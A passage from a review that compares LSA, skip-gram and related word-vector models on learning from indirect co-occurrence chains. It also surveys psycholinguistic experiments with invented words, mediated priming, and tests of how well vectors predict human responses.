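Let M be a symmetric table of words by neighbours. The dot products between its rows are the cells of M². After truncation they become a weighted sum of M², M⁴, M⁶ and so on, so only chains with an even number of links contribute. The corresponding sum for LSA contains B, B², B³ and so on, where B already holds the direct links, so chains of every length contribute. LSA therefore makes a word more similar to the words it appears with, as well as to words that have similar neighbours.

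LSA gives quite different results for the small example with a and b. If each pair is a two-word document and the counts are unweighted, the cosine of a and b is 0 with all dimensions, 0.20 with six, and −0.66 with three to five. With one dimension it is 1, but so is the cosine of every other pair of words. The four-link chain affects the cosine in LSA, but whether it raises or lowers it depends on the number of dimensions.

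In *Organizing the space and behavior of semantic models* (2014), Rubin, Kievit-Kylar and colleagues compared the two kinds of table directly. They built nine tiny corpora of two-word documents, so that a window and a document cover the same text. In their main example, *dog* occurs with *pet* and *furry*, *wolf* with *furry* and *wild*, and *sparrow* with *wild* and *flying*. *Dog* shares a neighbour with *wolf* but not with *sparrow*. *Dog* and *sparrow* are both animals, though, and a chain of four links joins them (dog – furry – wolf – wild – sparrow).

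Rubin and colleagues checked how well each model's cosines matched three relations between words. These are the average rank correlations:

| | Appear together | Have similar neighbours | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour table | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Neighbour table with SVD | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Document table | 1.00 | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| Document table with SVD, as in LSA | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.15 |

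Compression lets the document table detect similar neighbours, which is what LSA is known for. Only the neighbour table groups *sparrow* with *dog*. Even chains explain this grouping, because in these corpora an even number of links always joins two words of the same category, while an odd number always joins an animal to a description.

The scores overstate how well both kinds of SVD perform, because Rubin and colleagues chose the best number of dimensions separately for each relation. In one corpus, SVD on the document table scored 0.94 for words that appear together when it used four or five dimensions, but 0.59 when it used two. But the category score puts LSA at a disadvantage because it falls whenever *dog* is close to *pet*, so a low score doesn't prove that the four-link chains had no effect.

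Even so, the clearest result in the deletion experiment by Altszyler and colleagues was on a test of categories, so these scores make it more likely that part of the contrast between skip-gram and LSA arose because skip-gram used windows of nearby words and LSA used documents.

### Repetition without new information

Skip-gram may also have lost points in that experiment because deletion left it with less training. Torabi Asr and Jones (2017) provide evidence on this in *An Artificial Language Evaluation of Distributional Semantic Models*, although they were studying a different question. They used a 21-word language with Elman's 1990 grammar, which produces sentences such as "woman see book" and "monster eat man". They trained skip-gram and an SVD of a PMI table on the same word pairs, with a window wide enough to cover a whole sentence.

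Their category score is the average cosine between words of the same category, such as *cookie* and *sandwich*, minus the average between words of different categories. Their sentence score is the average cosine between words that can share a sentence, such as *eat* and *cookie*, minus the average between words that can't, such as *smash* and *cookie*. With the best settings for each method, the results were:

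| Sentences | Method | Category score | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | SVD | 0.828 | 0.253 |
| 1,000 | Skip-gram | 0.535 | 0.113 |
| 10,000 | SVD | 0.832 | 0.258 |
| 10,000 | Skip-gram | 0.775 | 0.092 |

The grammar allows at most 92 different sentences, so a random sample of 1,000 almost certainly includes them all. The other 9,000 are repetitions. They barely change the scores for SVD, but they raise skip-gram's category score by 0.24, and most of that gain must come from extra training. So removing text can lower skip-gram's score a lot even if that text contained nothing new. Torabi Asr and Jones trained skip-gram on only one pass through the text, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be with several.

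The category score isn't a test of indirect learning, because words in the same category are only two links apart. Some even appear together, as in "man chase woman".

Both methods have low sentence scores, which might suggest that they fail to learn which words go together. But skip-gram keeps much of this information in its context vectors. Adding each word's target vector w and context vector c gives the dot product

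(w₁ + c₁) · (w₂ + c₂) = w₁ · w₂ + c₁ · c₂ + w₁ · c₂ + c₁ · w₂

Training raises the last two terms when the words appear together. When Torabi Asr and Jones combined the vectors this way, skip-gram's sentence score rose steadily with more text, and its category score improved slightly. The equivalent change to SVD raised its sentence score a little but significantly lowered its category score. How the two methods compare can therefore depend on which of skip-gram's vectors the researcher keeps.

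### Following the chains only when needed

A model can also use indirect links without compressing anything. In *Distributional Graph*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, Mao (2023) proposed storing the direct counts as a network in which each word is a node and each link records how often two words occurred together. To measure how related two words are, activation starts at one word and spreads from each word to its neighbours in proportion to the counts. Relatedness is the amount that reaches the other word along the shortest paths. This amount falls quickly with distance. A path of two links that each pass on 0.4 of their activation delivers 0.16, and a path of four links that each pass on 0.2 delivers 0.0016.

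In the chain from *microprocessor* through *computer* and *science* to *quantum*, suppose each link has a count of 1. *Microprocessor* passes everything to *computer*, *computer* passes half to *science*, and *science* passes half of that to *quantum*, which receives 0.25. Without the link between *computer* and *science*, *quantum* would receive nothing. If that link's count doubles, *quantum* receives 1 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22. Text that contains neither *microprocessor* nor *quantum* can therefore first raise their relatedness and then lower it, much as it can change the leading eigenvector of a table.

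The models differ in what they store. In LSA, new text about computers and science can change the vector for *microprocessor*. In Mao's network, the same text leaves every link to *microprocessor* unchanged, and its effect appears only when the program calculates relatedness. If people's judgements reflected indirect links, that alone would not show whether the links had shaped what people learned or only how they retrieved it.

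Mao tested the idea in a simulated world of people and animals, using ten corpora of about 14,000 short sentences each, where only people trap animals. But tigers chase and catch things as people do, so a good model should rate *tiger* as a more likely trapper than *rabbit*. Mao compared 3,024 variants of networks and vector spaces on verbs that occurred with only some of the nouns. The best network had an average rank correlation of 0.901 with the correct order, and the best vector space had 0.758. That vector space took relatedness directly from the table of counts, so it scored *tiger* and *rabbit* both zero.

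The test's design favours the network. Mao defined the correct score for an unseen noun as its similarity to the nouns that did occur with the verb. This corresponds to a chain such as tiger – chase – Mary – trap, the kind of path that activation follows in the network. Mao used SVD only to compare words' rows and didn't use it to fill in empty cells, which LSA did for *trees* in the nine titles. Mao also left out skip-gram, which can estimate an unseen pair from the dot product of a target vector and a context vector. The result shows that the network works, but it doesn't rule out that vectors could do the same.

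Mao also proved that the two approaches can give the same value. If the activation is divided up in a suitable way, the amount that meets after spreading from two words equals the cosine between vectors built from longer chains.

### Erasing the links between months

Researchers have also removed direct links between words from real counts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, from February 2026, starts from the observation that the vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order. The researchers built the table M, which skip-gram approximately compresses, for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They then set the cell for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that appear together as often as chance predicts.

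With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The researchers left *May* out when they located the circle because the word has another meaning. The dot products between the months came close to the associations that the researchers had erased.

The experiment changed 144 of the table's 625 million cells and left every other count alone. This was a milder change than the one described in the paper's abstract, which says that all sentences in which two months occur together were removed. Deleting those sentences would also have reduced other counts, such as those for *December* with *snow*. Like Nava and Wyart, the researchers calculated the vectors from the table's eigenvectors and didn't train Word2vec, and they didn't test LSA either.

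They explain the circle's survival by a hidden variable, the time of year. Suppose each word i has a season tᵢ when it is most common, and its probability at time t is

P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the season is the only thing that connects two words, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. *December* then occurs more often with *ski* than with *beach*, and every seasonal word provides evidence about where *December* belongs. After a constant one, the leading eigenvectors are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle a year, which puts the months on a circle. Their eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erasure always affects the same 144 cells. With enough seasonal words, it makes almost no difference.

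To check this, the researchers made a small table from the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words, and again erased the links between months. The circle came back, but not when they used the number words from *one* to *seventeen* instead. With 100 seasonal words the reconstruction was very good, and adding seasonal words reduced the error faster than adding random ones.

*Reconstructing Maps from Text*, by contrast, controlled which words occurred together in its first experiment and found that such models needed direct co-occurrence to recover maps from language. The hidden-variable account would predict this if the controlled text had few other words that vary with place, since the model would then have little from which to infer how words that never appear together are related.

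The circle of months isn't evidence of indirect learning, and neither are the analogies that survived when Korchinski and colleagues erased pairs such as *king* and *queen*. The chain December – ski – January has only two links, and each comes from text that names a month. To test for indirect learning, researchers would have to change cells such as the one for *ski* and *snow* and see whether the months moved.

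### Consequences for the three views

In these experiments, only the four-link pairs isolate the effect of text that contains neither word, and their results count against Altszyler and colleagues' explanation of their own findings. Skip-gram can use long chains, as they said, but truncated SVD used the same chains just as fully. If LSA fails to use them, the cause must be its table of documents or its number of dimensions.

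These results partly support Landauer and Dumais, since they show that compression can give a word's vector information from text that doesn't contain the word. But none of these researchers trained LSA on ordinary passages, so the results can't show that the benefit is as large as Landauer and Dumais claimed.

The view that both methods compress nearly the same counts fits the results for four-link pairs best, because skip-gram and SVD behaved alike when given the same large set of pairs. But that view holds only for methods that start from the same kind of table. When Rubin and colleagues replaced neighbours with documents in the table and kept the text and the compression the same, the category score fell from 1.00 to 0.15.

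## Whether people learn through indirect links between words

How LSA and skip-gram use indirect links matters to psychology only if people use such links too. If people learn nothing about a word from text that lacks it, a method that learns a lot this way is a worse model of them. If people do learn this way, they should relate two words that share a neighbour but never appear together, longer chains of links should also have some effect, and reading should improve people's knowledge of words that are missing from the text. Experiments support the prediction about shared neighbours, at least for adults. The evidence on longer chains is hard to interpret, and there is very little on missing words.

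### Foobly apples and foobly mipps

Real words make it hard to test whether people learn from shared neighbours, because words with similar neighbours often appear together as well. Torabi Asr and Jones note that psycholinguists have never managed to choose real words that separate the two cleanly, so researchers invent words instead.

In *Experience and maturation*, Savic, Unger and Sloutsky (2023) played sentences such as "Sally saw a foobly mipp" to 148 children and 116 adults in four experiments. *Foobly* came before *apple* in some sentences and before *mipp* in others, but *apple* and *mipp* never appeared in the same sentence. Another set of sentences paired *dodish* with *horse* and *geck* in the same way. The sentences contained no other clues to what a mipp was.

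To test the link between *mipp* and *apple*, they showed pictures of apples, and in most of the experiments other fruits too, and asked whether each one was a mipp or a geck. They did the same with *geck* and *horse*. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent. The effect sizes below give the distance between a group's average and 50 per cent, in standard deviations:

| Sentences heard | Age | Effect size for shared links | Better than guessing? |
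|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.16 | no |
| 80 | adult | 2.83 | yes |
| 120 | 4 to 5 | 0.42 | no |
| 120 | adult | 1.52 | yes |
| 80 | 5 to 6 | 0.22 | no |
| 80 | 7 to 8 | 0.46 | yes, slightly |
| 80 | adult | 0.99 | yes |

The youngest children did learn which words went together. When Savic and colleagues asked them to finish a sentence that ended in *foobly*, the children chose *apple* or *mipp* more often than they would by chance, though less often than adults did.

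In the remaining experiment, Savic and colleagues tripled the training to check whether four-year-olds just needed more practice. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score, these children reached 0.53 on direct links, slightly more than the 0.47 that adults had reached with the shorter training. But only 27 per cent of the children beat chance on the shared links, compared with 81 per cent of the adults who had the same long training. Strong direct links are evidently not enough, and the researchers conclude that the ability to combine them matures separately and more slowly.

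The adults' scores are slightly inflated because Savic and colleagues left out adults who scored below 25 per cent. They excluded five in the 80-sentence experiment with four-year-olds and six in the one with triple training. People who guess on 48 two-way choices rarely score that low, so these adults had probably noticed the pattern and answered against it, perhaps reasoning that an apple already has a name. Including them in the 80-sentence experiment did not change the conclusion, but it would have made the effect size smaller than 2.83.

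Having only two sets of words also made the task easier. A participant could succeed by sorting everything into a *foobly* group and a *dodish* group, but a real vocabulary doesn't divide so easily.

### What the models make of the same sentences

The sentences are simple enough to work out what each kind of table does with them, if one ignores filler words such as *Sally* and *saw*. These are the cosines:

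| | *foobly* and *apple* (direct) | *mipp* and *apple* (shared) |
|---|---|---|
| Document table, uncompressed | 0.71 | 0 |
| Document table, two dimensions, as in LSA | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour table, uncompressed | 0 | 1 |

Four-year-olds learn the direct links and miss the shared ones, like the uncompressed document table. Adults learn both, like LSA. The neighbour table, which is the kind that skip-gram compresses, has the opposite pattern to the children, because *foobly* and *apple* have different neighbours. (Skip-gram does record the direct link, but as a high dot product between a target vector and a context vector.)

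The comparison is only suggestive, because the filler words would change the numbers and nobody thinks four-year-olds literally learn by SVD with too many dimensions. But it points to a problem for both methods as theories of development. The children and adults learned different things from the same sentences, whereas LSA's vectors depend only on the text and the settings, and skip-gram's only on those and chance. To fit the children's results, a modeller would have to change some setting with age, such as how strongly the model compresses.

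The adults' success, meanwhile, doesn't favour either method, since both can relate *mipp* to *apple*.

### Age and repetition

In *Building Interconnected Networks of Word Knowledge Over Time*, Unger, Savic and Sloutsky (2025) asked whether younger children would catch up if they heard the sentences again on other days. They told the *foobly* story in three sessions within a month to 27 four-year-olds, 29 five-year-olds and 32 six-year-olds.

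The four-year-olds' links didn't get stronger from one session to the next. The five- and six-year-olds improved on both direct and shared links, except that the six-year-olds didn't improve on a picture test of direct links, probably because they had already done very well on it in the first session. Inattention is unlikely to explain the four-year-olds' results, since Unger and colleagues had excluded 16 four-year-olds who did badly on easy control questions.

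So five- and six-year-olds can learn shared links with enough repetition, although children of that age scored no better than chance in the 2023 study. The new version may also have been easier because it presented all the *foobly apple* sentences before any of the *foobly mipp* ones, so children met fewer new words at once.

Adults also need repetition to learn indirect links. Unger and colleagues describe a 1963 experiment in which McNeill gave adults similar sets of three invented words. After two or four repetitions, the adults mainly connected words that had appeared together. They needed six repetitions before they reliably connected words that had each appeared with the same third word.

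Landauer and Dumais were trying to explain the vocabulary of ten- and eleven-year-olds, but none of these experiments tested anyone between the ages of nine and seventeen. Children of seven or eight were still weak at forming shared links, so a ten-year-old may get less from indirect evidence than an adult would. However, Landauer and Dumais matched LSA's synonym score to that of college applicants.

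### Priming by invented words

Someone who calls an apple a mipp may have worked out the link only when asked, by reasoning that apples and mipps are both foobly, so a mipp might be a kind of apple. Semantic priming tasks leave less time for such reasoning.

*Rapid Semantic Integration of Novel Words Following Exposure to Distributional Regularities* (2019) reports an experiment in which undergraduates read the *foobly* sentences and then saw pictures of an apple and a horse. Two words appeared in sequence, and the students clicked on the picture that matched the second. They were about 15 milliseconds faster when both words came from the same set than when they came from different sets. Compared with an invented word they had never read, *foobly* and *dodish* sped up responses by 16.1 milliseconds, and *mipp* and *geck* by 16.6.

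These effects are very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the researchers found the same pattern in two further samples recruited online. *Exposure to co-occurrence regularities in language drives semantic integration of new words* (Savic, Unger and Sloutsky, 2022) reports a larger set of four experiments with 139 people, three using priming and one tracking eye movements. In these experiments, both kinds of exposure again linked new words to familiar ones.

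It is unclear whether *mipp* affects *apple* directly or only by reminding people of *foobly*. Mao's network relates words in the second way, by following stored links as needed. If people did the same, *mipp* should have a weaker effect than *foobly*. The two effects were almost equal, which seems to be evidence against this, but each has a standard error of about 6 milliseconds, so a real difference of several milliseconds could easily have gone undetected.

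The students also did a free association task, in which only 2.5 per cent of their responses to *mipp* and *geck* followed a shared link. This low rate doesn't show that shared links are weak, because the instructions asked for an invented word and *apple* isn't one.

### Meaning from a word's place in the sentence

People can also learn about a word from other words that are barely connected to it by co-occurrence, or not connected at all. *Distributional learning over meaningful words facilitates semantic inferences about previously unknown words* (Laver, Yun and colleagues, 2025) used an invented language in which verbs came last and nouns for people and animals usually came before nouns for things. In its main test of how this learning works, half of the 64 students first learned what 12 of the words meant, for example that *modi* means "doctor", while the others saw the same words without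 meanings. Everyone then went through 320 sentences, half of which contained none of those 12 words.

Finally, the students guessed the meanings of other words by choosing among three pictures, so chance was 33 per cent. Students who had learned the 12 meanings chose correctly 49 per cent of the time for words that had appeared in sentences with the ones they knew, and 44 per cent of the time for words that never had. The difference was not significant. Students who had learned no meanings did no better than chance, although they had learned the word order just as well.

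The two halves of the text shared at most six words, so few chains, if any, linked *modi* to the words in the other half. Without such a chain, LSA could not relate them. The students must have relied on each word's position in the sentence and the kind of sentence it was in. Neither LSA nor skip-gram records whether a word came before or after its neighbour, so both discard information that people can use.

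### From *lion* to *stripes*

Most research on longer chains uses real words. In mediated priming, a word speeds up the response to another through a third word that the person never sees. The standard example is *lion* priming *stripes* through *tiger*. *Mediated Priming in the Lexical Decision Task* (2000) points out that activation spreading through a network of words would produce this effect. Only some versions of the theories in which readers fit the two words together predict it. Chwilla and Kolk (2002) also reported priming across three steps.

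Kumar, Balota and Steyvers (2019), in *Distant Concept Connectivity in Network-Based and Spatial Word Representations*, measured how far such effects reach. They used a study in which people wrote down the first word that came to mind in response to each of 5,018 words. They joined two words if at least two people had given one in response to the other, then counted the steps between words in the resulting network. They also built two other networks, one that kept the direction of each association and one that joined words with similar sets of responses.

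Thirty-nine students then saw a word for 120 milliseconds, after which another word gradually emerged from behind a row of symbols. In the simplest network, they took longer to identify the second word when it was two steps from the first than when it was one step away, and longer still at three steps. The difference between three and four steps was not quite significant (p = 0.058). In the network with directions, even the difference between four and five steps was significant.

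Kumar and colleagues also asked 80 people to judge whether two words were related. There the times rose and then fell with distance, because people quickly reject words that are very far apart. The identification task avoids this problem, so Kumar and colleagues used it to compare the models:

| Predictors of identification time | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Word length, frequency and similar properties only | 13.3% |
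| + steps, simplest network | 22.2% |
| + steps, network with directions | 26.0% |
| + steps, network of similar responses | 27.0% |
| + Word2vec cosine | 28.0% |

Word2vec did slightly better than networks built from people's word associations, but its vectors came from 100 billion words of news, far more than anyone could read. Kumar and colleagues examined the three networks again in the 2020 journal version, *Distant Connectivity and Multiple-Step Priming in Large-Scale Semantic Networks*.

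They didn't test LSA, but they report that in an earlier Hebrew study, Kenett, Levi and colleagues' *The semantic distance task* (2017), the number of steps between words in an association network predicted relatedness judgements better than LSA or PPMI did. That network was also built from people's responses, which gives it an advantage over any method that uses only text. None of this shows whether LSA or Word2vec accounts better for mediated priming.

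### Whether the chain does the work

In all these studies, the words may have a weak direct link after all. An article about big cats could mention both lions and stripes. The association data can't rule this out, because they record only each person's first response and leave out any response that only one person gave. Suppose *stripes* is the first word that comes to mind for 1 per cent of people who see *lion*. If 150 people respond, there is a 56 per cent chance that at most one of them will write it down, and the network will then be missing the link.

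Even the number of steps between two words depends on the network. *Lion* and *stripes* are the standard example of words two steps apart, but they are 38 steps apart in the network of similar responses. Word2vec's cosine predicts the identification times without using the number of steps. Direct co-occurrence seems to matter even for words that can replace each other, such as *spoon* and *fork*. For such pairs, *Untangling Semantic Similarity* (Samir, Beekhuizen and Stevenson, 2020) found that a Word2vec measure of direct co-occurrence independently helped to predict priming.

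To produce the results of Kumar and colleagues, weak direct links would have to get steadily weaker with each extra step in the association network. This is plausible, since words that are close in such a network probably also appear together more often in text.

Even if activation travels from *lion* to *tiger* to *stripes*, the chain may affect only how people retrieve what they know, as in Mao's network, and not what they learn. Someone might learn from one book that lions are like tigers and from another that tigers have stripes, and then show mediated priming, even though neither book changed what they knew about the word it didn't mention.

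Kelly, Ghafurian and West (2020), in *Indirect Associations in Learning Semantic and Syntactic Lexical Relationships*, built a memory model that handles longer chains by adding levels of representation. This shows that a memory could work that way, but it doesn't show that people's memories do. The *foobly* experiments stop at two links. A cleaner test would teach people invented words joined by a four-link chain, like the pairs that Schlechtweg and colleagues gave to skip-gram and SVD.

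### Words that are missing from the text

In one sense, the *foobly* experiments already show that people learn about a word from sentences that don't contain it, since a sentence about a foobly apple affects what adults think a mipp is. But none of these experiments kept the number of *mipp* sentences the same while varying the number of *apple* sentences, as Landauer and Dumais did for LSA with their nonsense words. So they don't show how much the *apple* sentences contributed.

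Unger and colleagues found that children who had a stronger link between *foobly* and *mipp* also had a stronger link between *mipp* and *apple*. But the strength of the link between *foobly* and *apple*, which they learned from the sentences without *mipp*, made no detectable difference (p = 0.72). This is only weak evidence against indirect learning, because children found links with a familiar word easier. If most of them had learned that *foobly* goes with *apple*, there was little variation in that link to make a difference.

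The closest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the order in which children learn words. *Do Young Children Learn Words from the Company they Keep?* (Unger and James, 2025) used parents' reports on children aged 16 to 30 months to estimate the age at which half of children say each word. It also used transcripts of speech to children to measure how closely each word's contexts resemble those of words learned earlier. *Melon*, for example, scores highly if its contexts are similar to those of earlier words for food and different from those of earlier words for other things.

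Children learned high-scoring words sooner. This held even after Unger and James controlled for how common and concrete a word is, how long the sentences containing it are, and how many of the earlier words are similar in meaning. Hearing *juicy* with *apple* may later help a child learn *melon*, even though the earlier sentences never mentioned melons.

However, the study compares words and doesn't manipulate what children hear, and words with similar contexts may also appear together. *No frills* (Unger et al., 2023) argues that infants and children may learn mainly from simple co-occurrence, and that this is enough to explain what they know about similar meanings. That would resolve the apparent conflict between toddlers benefiting from shared contexts and four-year-olds failing to connect *mipp* with *apple*. Alternatively, toddlers may use shared contexts, and succeed because everyday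 words appear with many of the same words and occur far more often than *foobly* did.

None of these studies had people read ordinary text and then tested them on words that weren't in it, which would be the most important test of Landauer and Dumais's theory. Such a test would be hard because the effect the theory predicts is small. Their imaginary schoolchild has read 25,000 passages, 10 of them containing a certain word. If the child reads 50 paragraphs a day for another year and never meets the word again, their formula predicts that the chance of a right answer rises from 58 to 61 per cent, or to just under 60 per cent if a 70-word paragraph counts as only half a passage. An experimenter would have to keep the test words out of everything the children read for a year, find a comparison group that read much less, and then detect a difference of two or three questions in a hundred.

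A test with well-chosen text would be far easier. The experimenter could teach adults the word *mipp* in a few sentences and ask them what they think it means. Half of them would then read more about foobly apples, while the other half read the same amount about something else. Neither text would mention mipps. Everyone would then answer the question again.

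## How well each kind of vector predicts human behaviour

Experiments with invented words test learning directly, but they cover very few words. Most comparisons of word vectors with people use real words instead. Researchers check how closely the cosines between the words' vectors match the responses people gave to hundreds or thousands of words.

### Priming, association and ratings

Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert (2017) brought Word2vec into this kind of research in *Explaining human performance in psycholinguistic tasks with models of semantic similarity*. They trained skip-gram and continuous bag-of-words on 385 million words of film and television subtitles, on 2 billion words of web pages, and on both together. Their count-based model was an uncompressed PPMI table of words by neighbouring words.

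The priming data came from the Semantic Priming Project, in which people responded to 1,661 target words, each shown after one of four different primes. In the lexical decision task, people judged whether the target was a real word, and in the naming task, they read it aloud. Neither task required people to judge meaning. Mandera and colleagues first predicted the response times from the words' length, frequency and spelling. Then they added the cosine between the prime and target vectors and measured how much more of the variance they could explain.

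For free association, Mandera and colleagues compared the distribution of people's first responses to a cue word, P, with one made from the 30 words nearest to the cue, Q, using relative entropy:

D = Σ P(i) log₂ [P(i) / Q(i)]

D is zero when the two distributions are the same, so lower is better. In the last kind of task, people rate pairs of words. In SimLex-999 they rate only similarity, so *car* and *bike* score high but *car* and *petrol* score low. WordSim-353 has separate sets of similar and related pairs.

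These are the results with the best settings for each method:

| | PPMI, uncompressed | Continuous bag-of-words | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision (38.9% of variance without vectors) | 45.7% | 45.5% | 44.6% |
| Naming (31.2% without vectors) | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Free association (0.84 for random vectors, lower is better) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| WordSim-353, related pairs (correlation) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
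| WordSim-353, similar pairs (correlation) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| SimLex-999 (correlation) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Prediction does better on association and ratings, and there is almost nothing between the methods on priming. Skip-gram never comes first on its own.

The table has no column for LSA. Mandera and colleagues had planned to include it, but the web corpus had too many documents for an ordinary SVD, and the vectors they got from a substitute algorithm worked badly. For priming only, they used older 300-dimensional LSA vectors trained on 11 million words of TASA. These explained 43.9 per cent of the variance in lexical decision and 32.7 per cent in naming. Skip-gram's averages over all its settings were the same, although it was trained on at least 35 times as much text.

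An earlier study of 300 word pairs by Keith Hutchison and colleagues found that LSA did not predict priming. Mandera and colleagues suspect this was because the study measured priming by subtracting the response time after a related prime from the time after an unrelated one. Subtraction removes much of what the two times have in common and keeps the noise in both. If each time has a reliability of 0.8 and the two correlate at 0.7, their difference has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33. Hutchison and colleagues also included people's word associations among the predictors, which left less variation for LSA to explain.

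### What a small difference in fit can show

In lexical decision, PPMI explained 1.1 percentage points more variance than skip-gram. Mandera and colleagues report that this makes the data 5.77 × 10²⁴ times as likely under PPMI, a ratio called a Bayes factor. It is so large mainly because there were so many word pairs. For two regressions with equally many predictors, a common approximation is

Bayes factor ≈ [(1 − R₁²) / (1 − R₂²)]^(n/2)

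where n is the number of word pairs, and R₁² and R₂² are the shares of variance that the worse and the better model explain. With 0.446, 0.457 and 5,734 pairs, this comes to about 10²⁵. With 500 pairs and the same shares, it would be about 150. So a huge Bayes factor can go with a tiny difference in fit. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, though most targets appear in several of them, so it probably overstates the evidence.

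The difference may not come from counting versus predicting, because PPMI did best with subtitles and a window of three words on each side, while skip-gram did best with both corpora and a window of ten. In a smaller set of 236 Dutch pairs the order reversed, with skip-gram explaining 20.7 per cent of the variance and PPMI 16.2 per cent.

A more basic difficulty is that the different statistics of ordinary text are correlated. *Lion* and *tiger* often appear together, share many neighbours, and are connected by longer chains, so a model that used any one of these relations would predict that *lion* primes *tiger*. Uncompressed PPMI can't use the longer chains, yet it predicted priming at least as well as skip-gram did. The priming data therefore don't support the idea that people learn indirectly, but they aren't evidence against it either, because a model with indirect learning fits them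 nearly as well.

The models contain somewhat different information. A regression that combined PPMI, continuous bag-of-words and an older model called BEAGLE predicted lexical decision better than any one of them alone. Researchers would learn more about which statistics matter by choosing word pairs for which the models make different predictions than by averaging over thousands for which the predictions are mostly similar.

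### A different winner for each task

Wingfield and Connell, in *Understanding the role of linguistic distributional knowledge in cognition*, compared 540 models on 13 datasets. Some were Word2vec models and some were uncompressed count vectors. The rest used only direct co-occurrence, so their score for *cat* and *claws* depended on how often the two words appeared near each other and not on their other neighbours. The three corpora were the British National Corpus (a balanced collection of 100 million words of speech and writing), 200 million words of BBC subtitles, and the 2 billion words of web pages that Mandera and colleagues had used.

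| Task | Best kind of model | Best corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing synonyms | Word2vec | web pages |
| Rating similarity | Word2vec | web pages or subtitles |
| Rating relatedness | Word2vec | subtitles |
| Listing things that go together, such as *beach* and *summer* | Word2vec and direct co-occurrence, about equal | subtitles |
| Priming | count vectors | subtitles |
| Deciding whether a word is abstract or concrete | count vectors | British National Corpus |

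Wingfield and Connell conclude that people use their knowledge of word statistics flexibly. In their account, Word2vec is best at finding words that can replace each other, such as *error* and *mistake*, which is all a synonym test needs. Priming involves many kinds of relation, so a less specialised model suits it better. They arranged the tasks in order of "conceptual complexity" and found that both the best model and the best corpus changed gradually along the scale.

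The finding that no model is best everywhere is convincing because it holds across many settings. The explanation is less secure because it rests on a handful of tasks, which the researchers ordered themselves and which differ in other ways too. For the last task, they predicted people's decisions from how close each word was to *abstract* and *concrete*. *Concrete* is also a building material, so the result may depend partly on how often each corpus uses it in that sense. The corpora differ in size, quality and share of speech all at once. Cutting the web pages down to 100 million words would have shown whether size mattered.

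This comparison also leaves out LSA, because Wingfield and Connell relied on earlier work in which compression had brought little improvement and so did not use SVD. The two broadest comparisons of counting and predicting therefore provide very little evidence on the dispute between LSA and Word2vec. They also cover only static vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, so they don't show how these vectors compare with large language models.

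### Plain counts as a rival

Direct co-occurrence did surprisingly well for such a simple measure. In lexical decision, Wingfield and Connell's best count vectors added 5.2 percentage points to the explained variance, with a Bayes factor of 2.5 × 10¹⁸ over the best direct measure. By the formula above, this Bayes factor corresponds to a difference of only about 0.8 points, so counting how often the prime and target appear together gives about 4.4 of the 5.2 points. In naming, it gives about 1.4 of 2.4 points.

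Earlier researchers had seen something similar. Turney's method of counting direct co-occurrence on the web did as well on 50 questions from another English test as it had on the TOEFL test. Mandera and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Gabriel Recchia and Michael Jones, who compared PMI with LSA on corpora of 6 million and 417 million words and found that more text helped more than a more sophisticated algorithm did. A child can't simply get more text, but the result means that a good score doesn't prove a model's added complexity is responsible for it.

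Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, put plain counts up against Word2vec and GloVe on free association. Using responses from about 6,000 people, they correlated each model's scores with how often people gave each response, and also noted where each model ranked the commonest response among 3,951 candidates. A perfect model would put it first:

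| | Correlation, TASA | Correlation, Wikipedia | Median rank, TASA | Median rank, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain co-occurrence | 0.21 | 0.20 | 21 | 23 |
| Skip-gram | 0.25 | 0.24 | 26 | 21 |
| Continuous bag-of-words | 0.21 | 0.22 | 48 | 23 |
| GloVe | 0.20 | 0.19 | 56 | 52 |

(GloVe is at a disadvantage, because a programming error meant that they could test only its default settings.)

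Nematzadeh and colleagues suggest that models of word meaning may not need compression. But they point out that compression might help more with rare words, and most of the words in the association data are common. Landauer and Dumais's argument was about words that a reader has met only a few times, for which direct counts are least informative. Recchia and Nulty (2017), in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*, tried giving less weight to co-occurrences that involve rare words. PMI is unreliable for such words because a single coincidence can dominate it. If two words each occur in only one pair out of a million, and it is the same pair, their PMI is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8.

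Some patterns in free association are more informative than the overall correlations. For example, *asteroid* goes with *belt*, and *belt* goes with *buckle*, but *asteroid* and *buckle* are unrelated. Cosines can't easily reproduce this pattern, though plain counts can. If *asteroid* and *belt* had a cosine of 0.9, and so did *belt* and *buckle*, the angle within each pair would be about 26 degrees. *Asteroid* and *buckle* could then be at most 52 degrees apart, so their cosine would be at least 0.62. Earlier work had found this problem in LSA, and Nematzadeh and colleagues found it in Word2vec and GloVe.

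Association also has a direction, since one word may call up another much more often than the reverse, whereas a cosine is the same both ways. To get around this, Nematzadeh and colleagues converted dot products into probabilities:

p(w₂ | w₁) = exp(w₂ · w₁) / Z(w₁), where Z(w₁) = Σ exp(w · w₁)

with the sum running over all words w. The two directions can now differ, but only in a limited way. The dot product is the same in both, so it cancels, and the ratio of p(w₂ | w₁) to p(w₁ | w₂) is just Z(w₂)/Z(w₁). Each word has a single number that sets its asymmetry with every other word. On TASA, the correlation with people's asymmetries was 0.01 for skip-gram and 0.32 for GloVe. A topic model, which describes words by the topics they tend to occur in, reached 0.49.

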